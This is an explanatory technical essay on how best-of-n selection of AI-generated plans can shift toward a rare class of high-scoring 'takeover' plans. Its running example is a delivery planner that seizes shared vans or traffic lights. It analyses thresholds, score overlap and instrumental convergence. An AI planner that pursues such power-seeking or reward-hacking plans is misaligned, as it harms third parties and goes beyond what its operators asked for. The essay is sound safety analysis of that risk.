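# When best-of-n selection switches to a rare, higher-scoring class of plans

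## Choosing the best of many sampled plans

Best-of-n selection is a way to get a better output from a system by drawing n candidates independently, scoring each one and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers of language models use it to pick among answers to a prompt. In robotics, a version of it is called random shooting. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a planner that tries random sequences of actions, evaluates the reward of each resulting trajectory and picks the best.

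The highest-scoring of n sampled plans is usually a somewhat better version of what the system typically produces. But if a small share of the candidates belong to a separate class that scores higher and has far larger effects on the world, raising n can change the kind of plan the system carries out as well as its quality.

Suppose a parcel company asks an AI planner to reduce late deliveries in one city over the next three months. The planner writes n complete plans. A second program predicts the percentage of parcels that will arrive on time under each plan, and the company's software executes the plan with the highest prediction. Nearly all of the plans propose steps a competent manager would, such as reordering the routes, moving two drivers to the evening shift, or opening a pick-up point near the station. About one plan in 10,000 instead improves the on-time figure by taking control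 of things that other people depend on, such as by renting every spare van and loading bay in the city, or using the company's access to a shared traffic system to give its own vans green lights. These takeover plans score higher because they keep the company's vans from waiting, so more parcels arrive on time. They are also high-leverage plans, meaning that they affect the world much more than an ordinary plan for the same task.

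The base policy is the distribution that the planner draws from before any selection takes place. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call it the reference policy and note that best-of-n with n = 1 reproduces it. The choice of base policy matters. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts two ways of sampling a robot's action plans. Uniform sampling may be good enough for short sequences and small sets of actions but works poorly for long sequences, so the alternative is to sample near the actions that an already trained policy would take. How rare the takeover plans are also depends on the planner as well as on parcel delivery. A planner trained on the memos of cautious logistics managers would write them less often than one trained on the memoirs of monopolists.

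Best-of-n selection changes how often each of the base policy's plans comes out, without adding new ones. The exact weights follow from a theorem in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For any plan, let U be the share of base-policy draws that score no higher than it does. If no two plans tie, best-of-n multiplies the plan's probability by n × U^(n−1). With n = 100, a plan at the very top of the ranking becomes almost 100 times as likely, and a plan at the 99th percentile about 37 times as likely. Even a plan at the 90th percentile becomes more than 300 times less likely. The multiplier never exceeds n, so best-of-100 can raise a class's probability from one in 10,000 to at most one in 100. But when n is large, the planner's behaviour also depends on a small part of the base policy that seldom shows up in ordinary use.

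### The score and the true value

The score is the number used to rank the plans, while the true value is how good the outcome would be for the people concerned, counting all its effects. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, represents these as separate functions, a proxy reward and an intended task reward. Wahi concedes that the second is an idealisation, which researchers in practice approximate with independent tests, expert review or other imperfect measures. In the parcel example, the score is the predicted on-time percentage, which leaves out the rival couriers who can no longer find a van and the ambulance waiting at a red light.

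A gap between score and true value does harm only when the error favours some plans over others. If the prediction program overstates every plan's on-time figure by five points, the ranking and the winner stay the same, a point Wahi makes with a constant offset. When the error does favour some plans, selection tends to pick them. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) observes that a score can track the true value well on typical draws from the base policy and still fail on the outputs that best-of-n returns, which are not typical draws.

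To measure the gap between a plan's score and its true value, researchers build a setting in which they know both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this for text. They used a large reward model (a model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer) in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its outputs to do the scoring. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, did it for a simulated robot, which is closer to the planning case. A trained policy proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of arm movements. A simulator predicted what each would do over five control steps and scored it, half on safety and half on progress with the task, and the robot executed the winner before planning again. The team deliberately corrupted this simulator, for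 example by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects, and then rescored the chosen movements with an uncorrupted copy, whose score stands in for the true value.

Khattar and colleagues also distinguish two ways an unsafe movement can be selected. The scoring program may predict the violation but still give the movement the highest score, because progress with the task outweighs the penalty, or it may fail to predict the violation. Only the second requires a prediction error. The takeover plans could be selected in the first way even with a perfect prediction program, because they do get parcels delivered on time and the score counts nothing else. Whether that amounts to reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that fails the purpose of the score) depends on what the company wanted. The arithmetic of selection is the same either way, because best-of-n depends only on the ranking.

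### A mixture of two classes

The simplest model divides all plans into two classes. A draw from the base policy belongs to the rare class with probability ε, the base rate, and to the common class with probability 1 − ε. Each class has its own distribution of scores, and the rare class tends to score higher. For the parcel planner, ε is 1 in 10,000. How often the planner executes a rare plan depends on n, ε and the two score distributions. This frequency matters because of the size of a plan's effects, but that size does not enter the calculation.

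Work on language models already divides samples into classes in this way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives correct and incorrect answers separate score distributions and treats best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scoring answer of each kind. Shapira and colleagues split answers by whether they endorse a user's mistaken belief, and show that selection makes endorsement more common when endorsing answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Neither derivation depends on what the classes stand for, so both also apply to common and high-leverage plans.

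The planner executes a rare plan only if one turns up among the n candidates and outscores every common plan in the batch. The first condition can be met much more often than the second. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small language model repeatedly attempt competition mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the researchers used majority voting or a reward model to pick the final answer, the largest improvement in the share of problems solved over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Correct answers were usually among the candidates, but the selection methods often failed to pick them. The mixture model assumes a scorer that ranks rare plans highly when they appear.

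The model makes four simplifying assumptions. First, draws are independent, so the planner does not read its earlier plans before writing the next one. Second, the base policy stays fixed. This excludes methods such as the cross-entropy method, a refinement of random shooting in which the planner samples plans, refits its sampling distribution to the top scorers and samples again, because refitting changes ε. Third, the scorer stays fixed, so nobody repairs it after seeing what it rewards. Wahi calls this setting selection-induced concentration and distinguishes it from processes in which the policy or the evaluator adapts. Fourth, there are exactly two classes of plan. This is the crudest assumption, because a real planner would also produce plans between good management and a takeover, such as renting half of the city's spare vans.

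Here n is the number of candidates sampled for each decision, so a planner that makes many decisions draws far more than n plans in total. The robot that Khattar and colleagues tested could replan up to 40 times in one episode, with 75 candidates each time, for a total of up to 3,000 draws. A class of plans with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear in less than 1% of batches of 75, but at least once in about a quarter of episodes with 3,000 draws.

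Some authors expect such a class to exist because power and resources help with a great many goals. Nick Bostrom gave this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, its standard form in 2012. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies it to plans, arguing that the vast majority of plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal would be lethal to humans, because gathering resources and removing threats makes success likelier. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) supplies a counting argument: if staying alive leaves open more outcomes than dying does, then most reshufflings of an agent's goals favour staying alive, provided its choices follow its goals. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner has since objected to the essay's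 version because any statement about what most successful plans do presupposes a distribution over plans and a way of choosing among them. The mixture model specifies both, with the base policy as the distribution and best-of-n as the way of choosing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) grants that money and power are useful for many ends but argues that leading arguments, theorems included, fail to show that AI agents would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The mixture model does not settle these disputes; it assumes that a rare, higher-scoring, high-leverage class exists and derives what selection then does. The class need not be catastrophic. It could consist of plans for a company to corner the local market in vans, which would go well beyond what anyone asked for.

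### Selection pressure and its logarithm

The number of candidates, n, is the natural measure of selection pressure, or how strongly the procedure favours high scores, but its logarithm is often more informative. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score among n draws is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and it approaches that value as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result in its analysis of best-of-n. The bound grows very slowly with n. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the expected highest score by about one standard deviation, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by about 0.6 and requires 9,000 more plans.

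Another common measure is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which shows how far selection has moved the distribution of plans from the base policy. Each plan that selection might return has a ratio, which is its probability under selection divided by its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often selection returns each plan, and it is measured in nats. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, if selection makes every plan it returns ten times as likely as before.

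Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that many papers give as the exact value. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n picks the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when every possible output has a probability far below 1/n, as is usually the case for long written plans.

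| Candidates (n) | Expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean | Upper bound on KL divergence, in nats | Average number of rare plans in the batch, at ε = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.21 | 1 |

The second column treats all scores as draws from one normal distribution, so it describes a planner with no rare class.

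KL divergence is a poor way to detect a shift towards a rare class of plans. Gao and colleagues caution that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while producing little KL divergence. Suppose a change to the parcel planner raised the share of takeover plans from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and left the mix of plans within each class as it was. The KL divergence from this hundredfold increase would be 0.036 nats, about one per cent of the bound for best-of-100.

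Researchers usually plot sampling budgets on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies n by the same factor. This suits the slow growth just described, because a tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats to the KL bound once n is large, and a slowly shrinking amount to the top score. It also suits the wide range of budgets. Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 times per problem and cite AlphaCode, a competitive programming system that kept improving up to a million samples. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 samples, where the KL bound is about 10 nats. On an ordinary axis running to 10,000, everything below 1,000 would fit in the first tenth of the plot. On a logarithmic axis, Brown and colleagues' curves for the share of problems solved at least once look like a stretched S, and models from the same family have nearly the same curve, shifted left or right.

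## The switch when every rare plan outscores every common one

The simplest case of the mixture model is full separation, in which every rare plan outscores every common one. The parcel planner would meet this condition if traffic and a shortage of vans kept the predicted on-time rate of every ordinary plan below 96%, while every takeover plan scored at least 97%. The size of the gap doesn't matter, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. Under full separation, the planner executes a takeover plan whenever the batch contains at least one.

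### The formula

A single draw belongs to the common class with probability 1 − ε. Because the draws are independent, two draws both belong to it with probability (1 − ε)², and all n do with probability (1 − ε)^n. In every other case the batch contains a rare plan, and the highest-scoring rare plan wins. The probability of executing a rare plan is therefore

P(n) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

When ε is small, a simpler expression is almost as accurate. The natural logarithm of 1 − ε is very close to −ε, so (1 − ε)^n is very close to exp(−nε), and

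P(n) ≈ 1 − exp(−nε).

For the parcel planner with 10,000 candidates, the exact formula gives 63.214% and the approximation gives 63.212%. The approximation depends only on the product nε, the average number of rare plans in a batch. So a planner that writes takeover plans a tenth as often but samples ten times as many candidates will execute one just as often.

The table applies the exact formula to the parcel planner, whose base rate is 1 in 10,000. The last column assumes that the company makes one plan per quarter.

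| Candidates (n) | Chance of executing a takeover plan | Increase over the row above, in percentage points | Average time until the first takeover plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | – | 2,500 years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 250 years |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9 | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 8.5 | 2.6 years |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 53.7 | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 36.8 | 3 months |

The switch point is the n at which the selected plan is equally likely to come from either class. The chance that a batch contains no takeover plans is (1 − ε)^n, and setting this to one half gives n ≈ 0.69/ε, or about 6,931 candidates here. Batches of that size contain 0.69 takeover plans on average. Even at 10,000 candidates, where the average is one, 37% of batches contain none, and others contain two or more.

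Research on repeated sampling uses the same formula for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives it from independent attempts and checks it against data from a family of small language models on 128 mathematics problems, and from leading commercial and open models on 159 harmful requests that the models were supposed to refuse. On each individual problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. This evidence concerns only whether a rare output appears at all, but that is enough when every rare plan outscores every common one, because best-of-n then selects a rare plan whenever one is sampled.

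Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, apply the formula to both wanted and unwanted behaviour, such as a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure. As in the mixture model, they assume independent draws with a fixed chance of success. This excludes a model that reflects on its earlier answers, repairs code after seeing it fail, or adapts a prompt to get past another model's refusals.

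Wahi gives a small numerical example that happens to satisfy full separation. A model has five possible outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a base probability of 0.005 and a true value of only 0.10. Best-of-n returns this output with probability 1 − 0.995^n, which passes one half at n = 139. The average true value starts at 0.31, peaks at 0.68 when n = 8, and then falls towards 0.10. At the peak, best-of-n still returns the top-scoring output less than 4% of the time. Much of the early decline comes from the output with the second-highest score, which has a base probability of 0.035 and a true value of 0.40. Best-of-n returns it about 65% of the time at n = 59, and the rarest output displaces it only later. If a planner wrote several grades of takeover plan and the rarer grades scored higher, best-of-n could shift from one grade to the next in the same way as n grows.

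### The curve against the logarithm of n

Plotted against ln n, P(n) is a lopsided S-shaped curve. Its slope is very nearly nε × exp(−nε), which is largest when nε = 1, so the curve is steepest at n = 1/ε, where P is 63%. A 1% increase in n at that point adds about 0.37 percentage points to P. The more familiar logistic curve is symmetrical and steepest at 50%.

The curve is lopsided because its two ends behave differently. Far below 1/ε, the chance P of a takeover plan is close to nε, so cutting n to a tenth cuts P to about a tenth. Far above 1/ε, the chance of a common plan is exp(−nε), so multiplying n by ten raises that chance to its tenth power. On a logistic curve, the chance of executing a takeover plan at a tenth of the switch point would equal the chance of executing a common plan at ten times the switch point. Here the first is 6.7% and the second is 0.1%.

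Statisticians call this shape complementary log-log, after the transformation that turns it into a straight line. The transformed value, ln(−ln(1 − P)), is almost exactly ln n + ln ε, so it forms a straight line when plotted against ln n. A logistic curve would need ln(P/(1 − P)) instead. The base rate ε only adds a constant, so changing it shifts the curve along the ln n axis without changing its shape. If takeover plans were ten times rarer, the company would see the same S-shaped curve at values of n ten times larger.

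The transition therefore spans the same ratio of candidate counts for every base rate. P reaches 10% at about n = 0.105/ε and 90% at about n = 2.303/ε, a ratio of ln 0.1/ln 0.9, or roughly 22. For the parcel planner, this means going from 1,054 candidates to 23,025. With a base rate of one in a million, it would mean going from about 105,000 to 2.3 million. Raising P from 10% to 50% takes a 6.6-fold increase in n, and raising it from 50% to 90% takes a further 3.3-fold increase. Going from 1% to 99% takes about 458 times as many candidates.

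These widths hold for one task with one base rate, and an average over many tasks can rise much more slowly. Suppose the company operates in two cities, and the planner writes takeover plans at a rate of 1 in 1,000 for one and 1 in 100,000 for the other. The average chance of a takeover plan then reaches 10% at about 220 candidates and 90% at about 161,000, a 730-fold increase in candidates, with a nearly flat stretch around 50% in between. Schaeffer and colleagues found a more extreme version of this in real data. Failure fell exponentially on each problem, but the average over problems improved only as a power law because a few problems had tiny success rates. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law on harmful requests because it complied with every request within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the average.

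### No threshold against n itself

If the horizontal axis shows n instead of its logarithm, the curve is no longer S-shaped. It is steepest at the start and flattens as n grows. One more candidate changes the class of the winner only if all n earlier candidates were common and the new one is rare, which happens with probability ε(1 − ε)^n. That probability shrinks as n grows. The first thousand candidates add 9.5 percentage points to the parcel planner's chance of executing a takeover plan, the second thousand add 8.6, and the tenth thousand add 3.9.

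*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on solving more problems with a fixed sampling budget, treats the formula as the cumulative distribution of the number of attempts needed for a first success. Here, P(n) is the chance that the first takeover plan has appeared by draw n. The average wait is 10,000 draws, and half of all waits end within about 6,931, but the single most likely wait is one draw. Earlier draws don't affect later ones, so even after 9,999 harmless plans, the chance that the next is a takeover plan is still 1 in 10,000.

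The flat left-hand part of the logarithmic plot can therefore be misleading, since each extra candidate adds the most risk there. Suppose a takeover plan costs other firms and residents 50 million euros. The expected loss per decision is about 50,000 euros with 10 candidates and about 500,000 with 100. If scores are normally distributed, the best ordinary plan improves by only about one standard deviation between 10 and 100 candidates. Both budgets are far below the switch point, so a company that watched only for takeover plans becoming the usual choice would miss the tenfold increase in expected loss.

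Whether the change in behaviour counts as abrupt depends on how much a developer raises n at each step. Adding 100 candidates at a time never raises the chance of a takeover plan by more than one percentage point per step, but a tenfold increase from 3,200 candidates to 32,000 raises it from 27% to 96%. How abrupt the change is over time depends on how quickly sampling budgets grow.

### Coarse and sharp thresholds

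Mathematicians who study random structures have precise terms for how quickly such a probability rises. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) surveys the field. Its results concern monotone properties, which adding more of the random ingredient can never destroy. Containing at least one takeover plan is a monotone property of a batch, because replacing a common plan with a rare one can never leave the batch without a takeover plan if it already had one.

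Bollobás and Thomason proved that every monotone property has a threshold in a weak sense, apart from properties that always or never hold. The property almost never holds far below some critical value and almost always holds far above it, where "far" means by a factor that grows without limit. Perkins gives a short proof. The threshold is sharp if, as the structure grows, being any fixed percentage below or above the critical value, such as 1%, is enough, and coarse otherwise.

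Flipping a biased coin N times gives a simple sharp threshold. As the chance of heads passes one third, the probability that at least a third of the flips land heads jumps from near 0 to near 1 over a range of about 1/√N, which is negligible for large N. Triangles in a random network give a coarse threshold. If each possible link between m points exists with probability c/m and m is large, the number of triangles follows a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of rare, nearly independent events) with mean c³/6. The chance of at least one triangle is then 1 − exp(−c³/6), which is the full-separation formula with c³/6 in place of nε.

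The switch to takeover plans is coarse too. The probability of selecting one rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about 22,000 candidates, more than three times the switch point itself. Perkins reports a rule of thumb from earlier surveys that helps to explain this, which is that a threshold should be sharp unless the property depends on a few elements or on the presence of some small part. Under best-of-n with full separation, a single takeover plan in a batch of thousands decides the outcome. If the company's software instead followed whichever class supplied most of the candidates, the threshold would be sharp, but it would lie at a base rate of one half. The software would then almost never select a takeover plan from a planner that writes one in 10,000 draws.

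It is fair to call the switch "threshold-like" if that means the planner rarely chooses takeover plans when n is far below 1/ε and usually chooses them when n is far above it. But there is no particular n at which the planner's behaviour flips.

The transition does become sharp as ε shrinks if the number of candidates is written as a power of the base rate, n = ε^(−a). For the parcel planner, a = 0.5 means 100 candidates, a = 1 means 10,000 and a = 1.25 means 100,000. The average number of rare plans in the batch is then nε = ε^(1−a). If a is below 1, this average goes to 0 as ε shrinks, and so does P(n), which is never larger than nε. If a is above 1, the average grows without limit. Since 1 − ε is never larger than exp(−ε), P(n) is at least 1 − exp(−nε), so it goes to 1. At a = 1, P(n) tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

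| Base rate (ε) | P at a = 0.9 | P at a = 1 | P at a = 1.1 | Rise from 10% to 90%, as a share of the logarithmic distance from n = 1 to n = 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 63% | 80% | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 63% | 92% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 million | 15% | 63% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 1 in 10^16 | 2.5% | 63% | over 99.99% | 8% |

The last column shows why the transition looks steeper for rarer classes on a logarithmic plot that starts at n = 1 and runs past the switch. The 22-fold rise in n always spans about 1.34 factors of ten, while the distance from a single candidate to 1/ε grows from two factors of ten in the first row to sixteen in the last. Getting from 10% to 90% still takes 22 times as many candidates, however rare the class is. The last row is also impractical, since a single decision would take about 10^16 candidates.

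### A ceiling for every other case

Full separation is the worst case for a given base rate ε. Whatever the scores, the planner can execute a rare plan only if the batch contains one, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n when draws are independent. No other pair of score distributions can therefore produce a higher curve. Even a scorer deliberately built to find takeover plans could at most match it.

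The simpler limit, nε, needs even fewer assumptions. Each of the n candidates is rare with probability ε, so it is both rare and the winner with probability at most ε. Exactly one candidate wins, so the probability that the winner is rare is the sum of these n probabilities, which is at most nε. The argument requires only that each candidate, taken by itself, has probability ε of being rare. The limit therefore holds for any scores and any way of breaking ties, even if the draws are not independent.

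*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the multiplier on each answer's probability that also holds when the model often repeats answers. The multiplier is a sum of n terms, each a power of the probability that a fresh draw scores below the answer times a power of the probability that it scores no higher. No term can exceed 1, so the multiplier is still at most n, and summing over all rare plans again gives an upper bound of nε on the chance of selecting one.

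Dependent draws can reach the simpler limit exactly. Suppose the planner picks n plans at random, without repeats, from a list of 10,000 that includes one takeover plan. Each pick on its own has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the takeover plan. The batch contains it with probability n/10,000, which equals nε and is slightly more than independent draws would give. The chance of executing it therefore rises in a straight line with n and reaches certainty at n = 10,000. Repeating plans makes the chance lower than independent draws would. If the planner wrote one plan and copied it n − 1 times, the chance would stay at 1 in 10,000 for any n.

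For small batches, the limit nε and the full-separation curve are nearly equal. With 1,000 candidates, nε is 10% and the curve is at 9.5%. At 10,000 candidates nε reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. Below 10,000, it gives a company a guarantee that does not depend on the quality of its scorer. If the base rate really is 1 in 10,000, a company can guarantee that the chance of a takeover plan is at most 0.1% per decision by using no more than 10 candidates. The limits add across decisions, so four decisions a year with 100 candidates each carry a total chance of at most 4%.

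When the scores of rare and common plans overlap, the probability of selecting a rare plan stays below the full-separation curve, because a common plan still wins some batches that contain a rare one. Yano and colleagues show that this probability can then approach 1 at a polynomial rate instead of a faster, exponential one.

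## How overlapping scores delay, flatten or cancel the switch

When the scores of the two classes overlap, an ordinary plan can beat every takeover plan in its batch. How often this happens depends mostly on the upper ends of the two score distributions, because the winner of a large batch nearly always comes from one of them.

### The general formula

Let f_R(s) be the density of the rare class at score s, meaning how thickly its plans cluster there, and let F_R(s) be the share of rare plans that score below s. Let f_B(s) and F_B(s) be the same quantities for the common, benign class. If no two plans tie, the probability of executing a rare plan is

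P(n) = ∫ nε f_R(s) [(1 − ε)F_B(s) + εF_R(s)]^(n−1) ds.

The factor n is there because any of the n candidates could be the winner. A given candidate is rare and scores in a narrow interval of width ds around s with probability ε f_R(s) ds. The square bracket is the probability that one other candidate, from either class, scores below s, and raising it to the power n − 1 gives the probability that all the others do. The integral adds up these probabilities over every score the winner could have.

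Under full separation, F_B(s) equals 1 at every score a rare plan can get, and the integral reduces to 1 − (1 − ε)^n. If both classes have the same score distribution, P(n) equals ε for every n, because the scores carry no information about class.

### Tail odds

Among plans that score close to s, the ratio of rare plans to common ones is

ε f_R(s) / ((1 − ε) f_B(s)).

The tail odds are the ratio of takeover plans to other plans at a given high score. Odds of 1 mean that half of the plans at that score are takeover plans, and odds of 9 mean that 90% are. P(n) is the share of takeover plans at the winner's score, averaged over the scores the winner might have. Sampling more candidates affects P(n) only by raising the winner's score, so whether the planner switches to takeover plans depends on how the tail odds change as scores rise.

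In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) take the average true value of a language model's outputs at each rank and weight it by n × U^(n−1), as given earlier. They prove that the weighted average, plotted against n, has no more turning points than the average true value plotted against rank. If a rare plan counts as 1 and a common plan as 0, the weighted average is P(n), the chance of selecting a takeover plan. If tail odds rise with the score throughout, every extra candidate raises P(n). If they rise and then fall, P(n) has at most one peak.

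Partial separation puts a lower bound on P(n). Suppose no ordinary plan can score above 96%, but one in ten takeover plans does. Best-of-n then selects a takeover plan whenever the batch contains one of these, so P(n) is at least 1 − (1 − ε/10)^n. The switch therefore comes no later than about 69,000 candidates, whatever the other takeover plans score.

### Normal scores with equal spread

Suppose the predicted on-time percentages of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Takeover plans have the same distribution, shifted up by δ standard deviations. Measuring s in standard deviations above the ordinary mean, the logarithm of the tail odds is almost exactly

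δs − δ²/2 − ln(1/ε).

This is a straight line with slope δ, so takeover plans become steadily more common at higher scores and eventually dominate. The classes tie at

s* = (ln(1/ε) + δ²/2) / δ.

With a gap of three standard deviations, takeover plans average 86%, and the tie is at 4.57 standard deviations, or about 89%.

Overlap makes little difference if the gap δ is at least about √(2 ln(1/ε)), which is 4.3 for the parcel planner. At that gap, the tie falls at the average score of a takeover plan. The best of 10,000 ordinary plans seldom beats that score, so a typical takeover plan usually wins if one appears. Numerical integration of the general formula shows that the switch comes later when the gap is smaller.

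| Gap between the class means (δ) | Score at which the classes tie (s*) | Chance of a takeover plan at n = 10,000 | Switch point | Candidates needed to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | – | 63% | 6,931 | 1,054 to 23,025 (22-fold) |
| 4.3 | 4.3 | 48% | 10,600 | 1,300 to 46,000 (35-fold) |
| 3 | 4.6 | 19% | 72,000 | 3,700 to 850,000 (230-fold) |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.7% | 22 million | 110,000 to 5.2 billion (about 50,000-fold) |
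| 1 | 9.7 | 0.3% | 2 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^13 to 10^31 (about 6 × 10^17-fold) |

With a gap of three standard deviations, only one ordinary plan in 740 scores as high as the average takeover plan. But ordinary plans are so much more numerous that a batch of 72,000 contains about 97 of them above that score, and only about seven takeover plans in total. A takeover plan scores highest in about half of such batches. With a gap of one standard deviation, the switch exists only in theory, because a planner that wrote a million plans a second would need about 60 million years to reach it.

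The rise also spreads over a wider range of scores as the gap δ shrinks. For the takeover share at the winner's score to go from 10% to 90%, the tail odds must grow 81-fold, which requires the score to rise by 4.4/δ standard deviations, or about 1.5 when δ = 3 and 4.4 when δ = 1. Raising the score by one standard deviation from s also requires roughly e^s times as many candidates, so each further increase takes more candidates than the last.

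The last part of the rise is especially slow. Going from 90% to 99% takes twice as many candidates when the scores are fully separated, but about 12 times as many when the gap is three standard deviations. The polynomial rate that Yano and colleagues derive for normal scores applies when the class that eventually wins has the wider spread. When the spreads are equal, their formula implies that the probability approaches 1 more slowly than any power of n, and Gui and colleagues prove the same for normal errors.

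Overlap also changes how the switch point depends on the base rate. With a gap of two standard deviations, lowering ε from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 moves the switch point from 22 million to about 34 billion, a factor of roughly 1,500, compared with 10 under full separation. A rough general rule uses k, the gap divided by √(2 ln(1/ε)). For k below 1, the switch point is approximately ε^(−a), where

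a = (k + 1/k)² / 4.

The exponent is 1 when k = 1, the same as under full separation, and about 1.56 when k = 1/2. The rule gives the right order of growth but underestimates the switch points in the table, by a factor of about two at δ = 3 and about six at δ = 1.

### Exponential tails and a permanent plateau

The upper tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster, so even a small shift eventually decides the outcome. An exponential tail thins out at a constant rate. Suppose ordinary plans become scarcer by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every 2 points of score, and takeover plans do the same but start 6 points higher, which is again a gap of three standard deviations. The tail odds are then about εe³, or 0.002, at every score above the takeover plans' starting score.

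The chance of executing a takeover plan therefore levels off at 0.2%. It is within 1% of that level at 100 candidates, and sampling 100 million would not raise it above 0.2%. Takeover plans are 20 times as common among winners as in the base policy. For them to win half the time, the gap would have to be ln(1/ε), or 9.2 standard deviations.

A lemma in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the same figure. It covers options whose scores are a fixed value plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with an exponential upper tail. Each option wins with probability proportional to e raised to its fixed value. One takeover plan with a fixed value 3 higher than that of 9,999 ordinary plans therefore wins with probability e³/(e³ + 9,999), or 0.2%. The chance that a takeover plan wins is the same when there are ten among 100,000 candidates.

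*Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (2016) describes a thought experiment by Yellott in which a person chooses from k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk, and the chance of choosing coffee should not depend on k. Yellott showed that, for three or more kinds of option with independent random scores, only the Gumbel family guarantees this for every k, so normal scores do not. An exact plateau is therefore a special case, but a near-plateau can last for any practical number of candidates. If the takeover plans' tail thinned out 10% more slowly than the ordinary plans' tail, the switch to takeover plans would eventually happen, but only with more than 10^28 candidates.

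### Classes with different spreads

Selection can also switch to a rare class whose average score is no higher, if its scores vary more. Suppose takeover plans have the same mean as ordinary plans but twice the standard deviation, because some are excellent and others are botched. The logarithm of the tail odds then grows with the square of the score. The switch point is about 880,000, far below the 22 million needed when takeover plans average two standard deviations higher but vary no more than ordinary ones. Gui and colleagues summarise the principle for normal errors as "scale beats shift", meaning that the class with the widest spread dominates at extreme scores, whatever its mean.

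Yano and colleagues give a simple estimate of where the wider class catches up when its mean is lower. If the means are μ_c and μ_w and the standard deviations are σ_c and σ_w, the estimate is

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

They apply it to correct and incorrect answers, and report that accounting for each class's share changed accuracy very little in their tests. But the share matters a great deal when a class is very rare. With equal means, the estimate gives n* = 1, but the actual switch point in the example above is 880,000.

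Small batches can be misleading when the rare class scores lower on average but its scores vary more. Suppose takeover plans average one standard deviation below ordinary plans and their scores have twice the spread. A random takeover plan then beats a random ordinary plan only 33% of the time, so going from one candidate to two lowers the chance of executing a takeover plan from 1 in 10,000 to about 0.65 in 10,000. A company that tested only small batches would conclude that selection filters out takeover plans. But at about 7.7 million candidates, a takeover plan becomes as likely to win as an ordinary one.

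Yano and colleagues attribute the direction of the curve's first step to which class wins more pairwise comparisons, and the final outcome to the tails of the score distributions. The curve can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four patterns for true reward under several selection methods, and calls the last one "reward grokking".

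If the rare class has the narrower spread, the switch may never happen. Suppose takeover plans score three standard deviations higher on average but have only 0.7 times the spread of ordinary plans. Tail odds rise to a maximum of 0.97 at a score of about 5.9 and then decline. The chance of executing a takeover plan peaks at about 49%, at around 140 million candidates, and then falls towards zero because the very highest scores come from ordinary plans.

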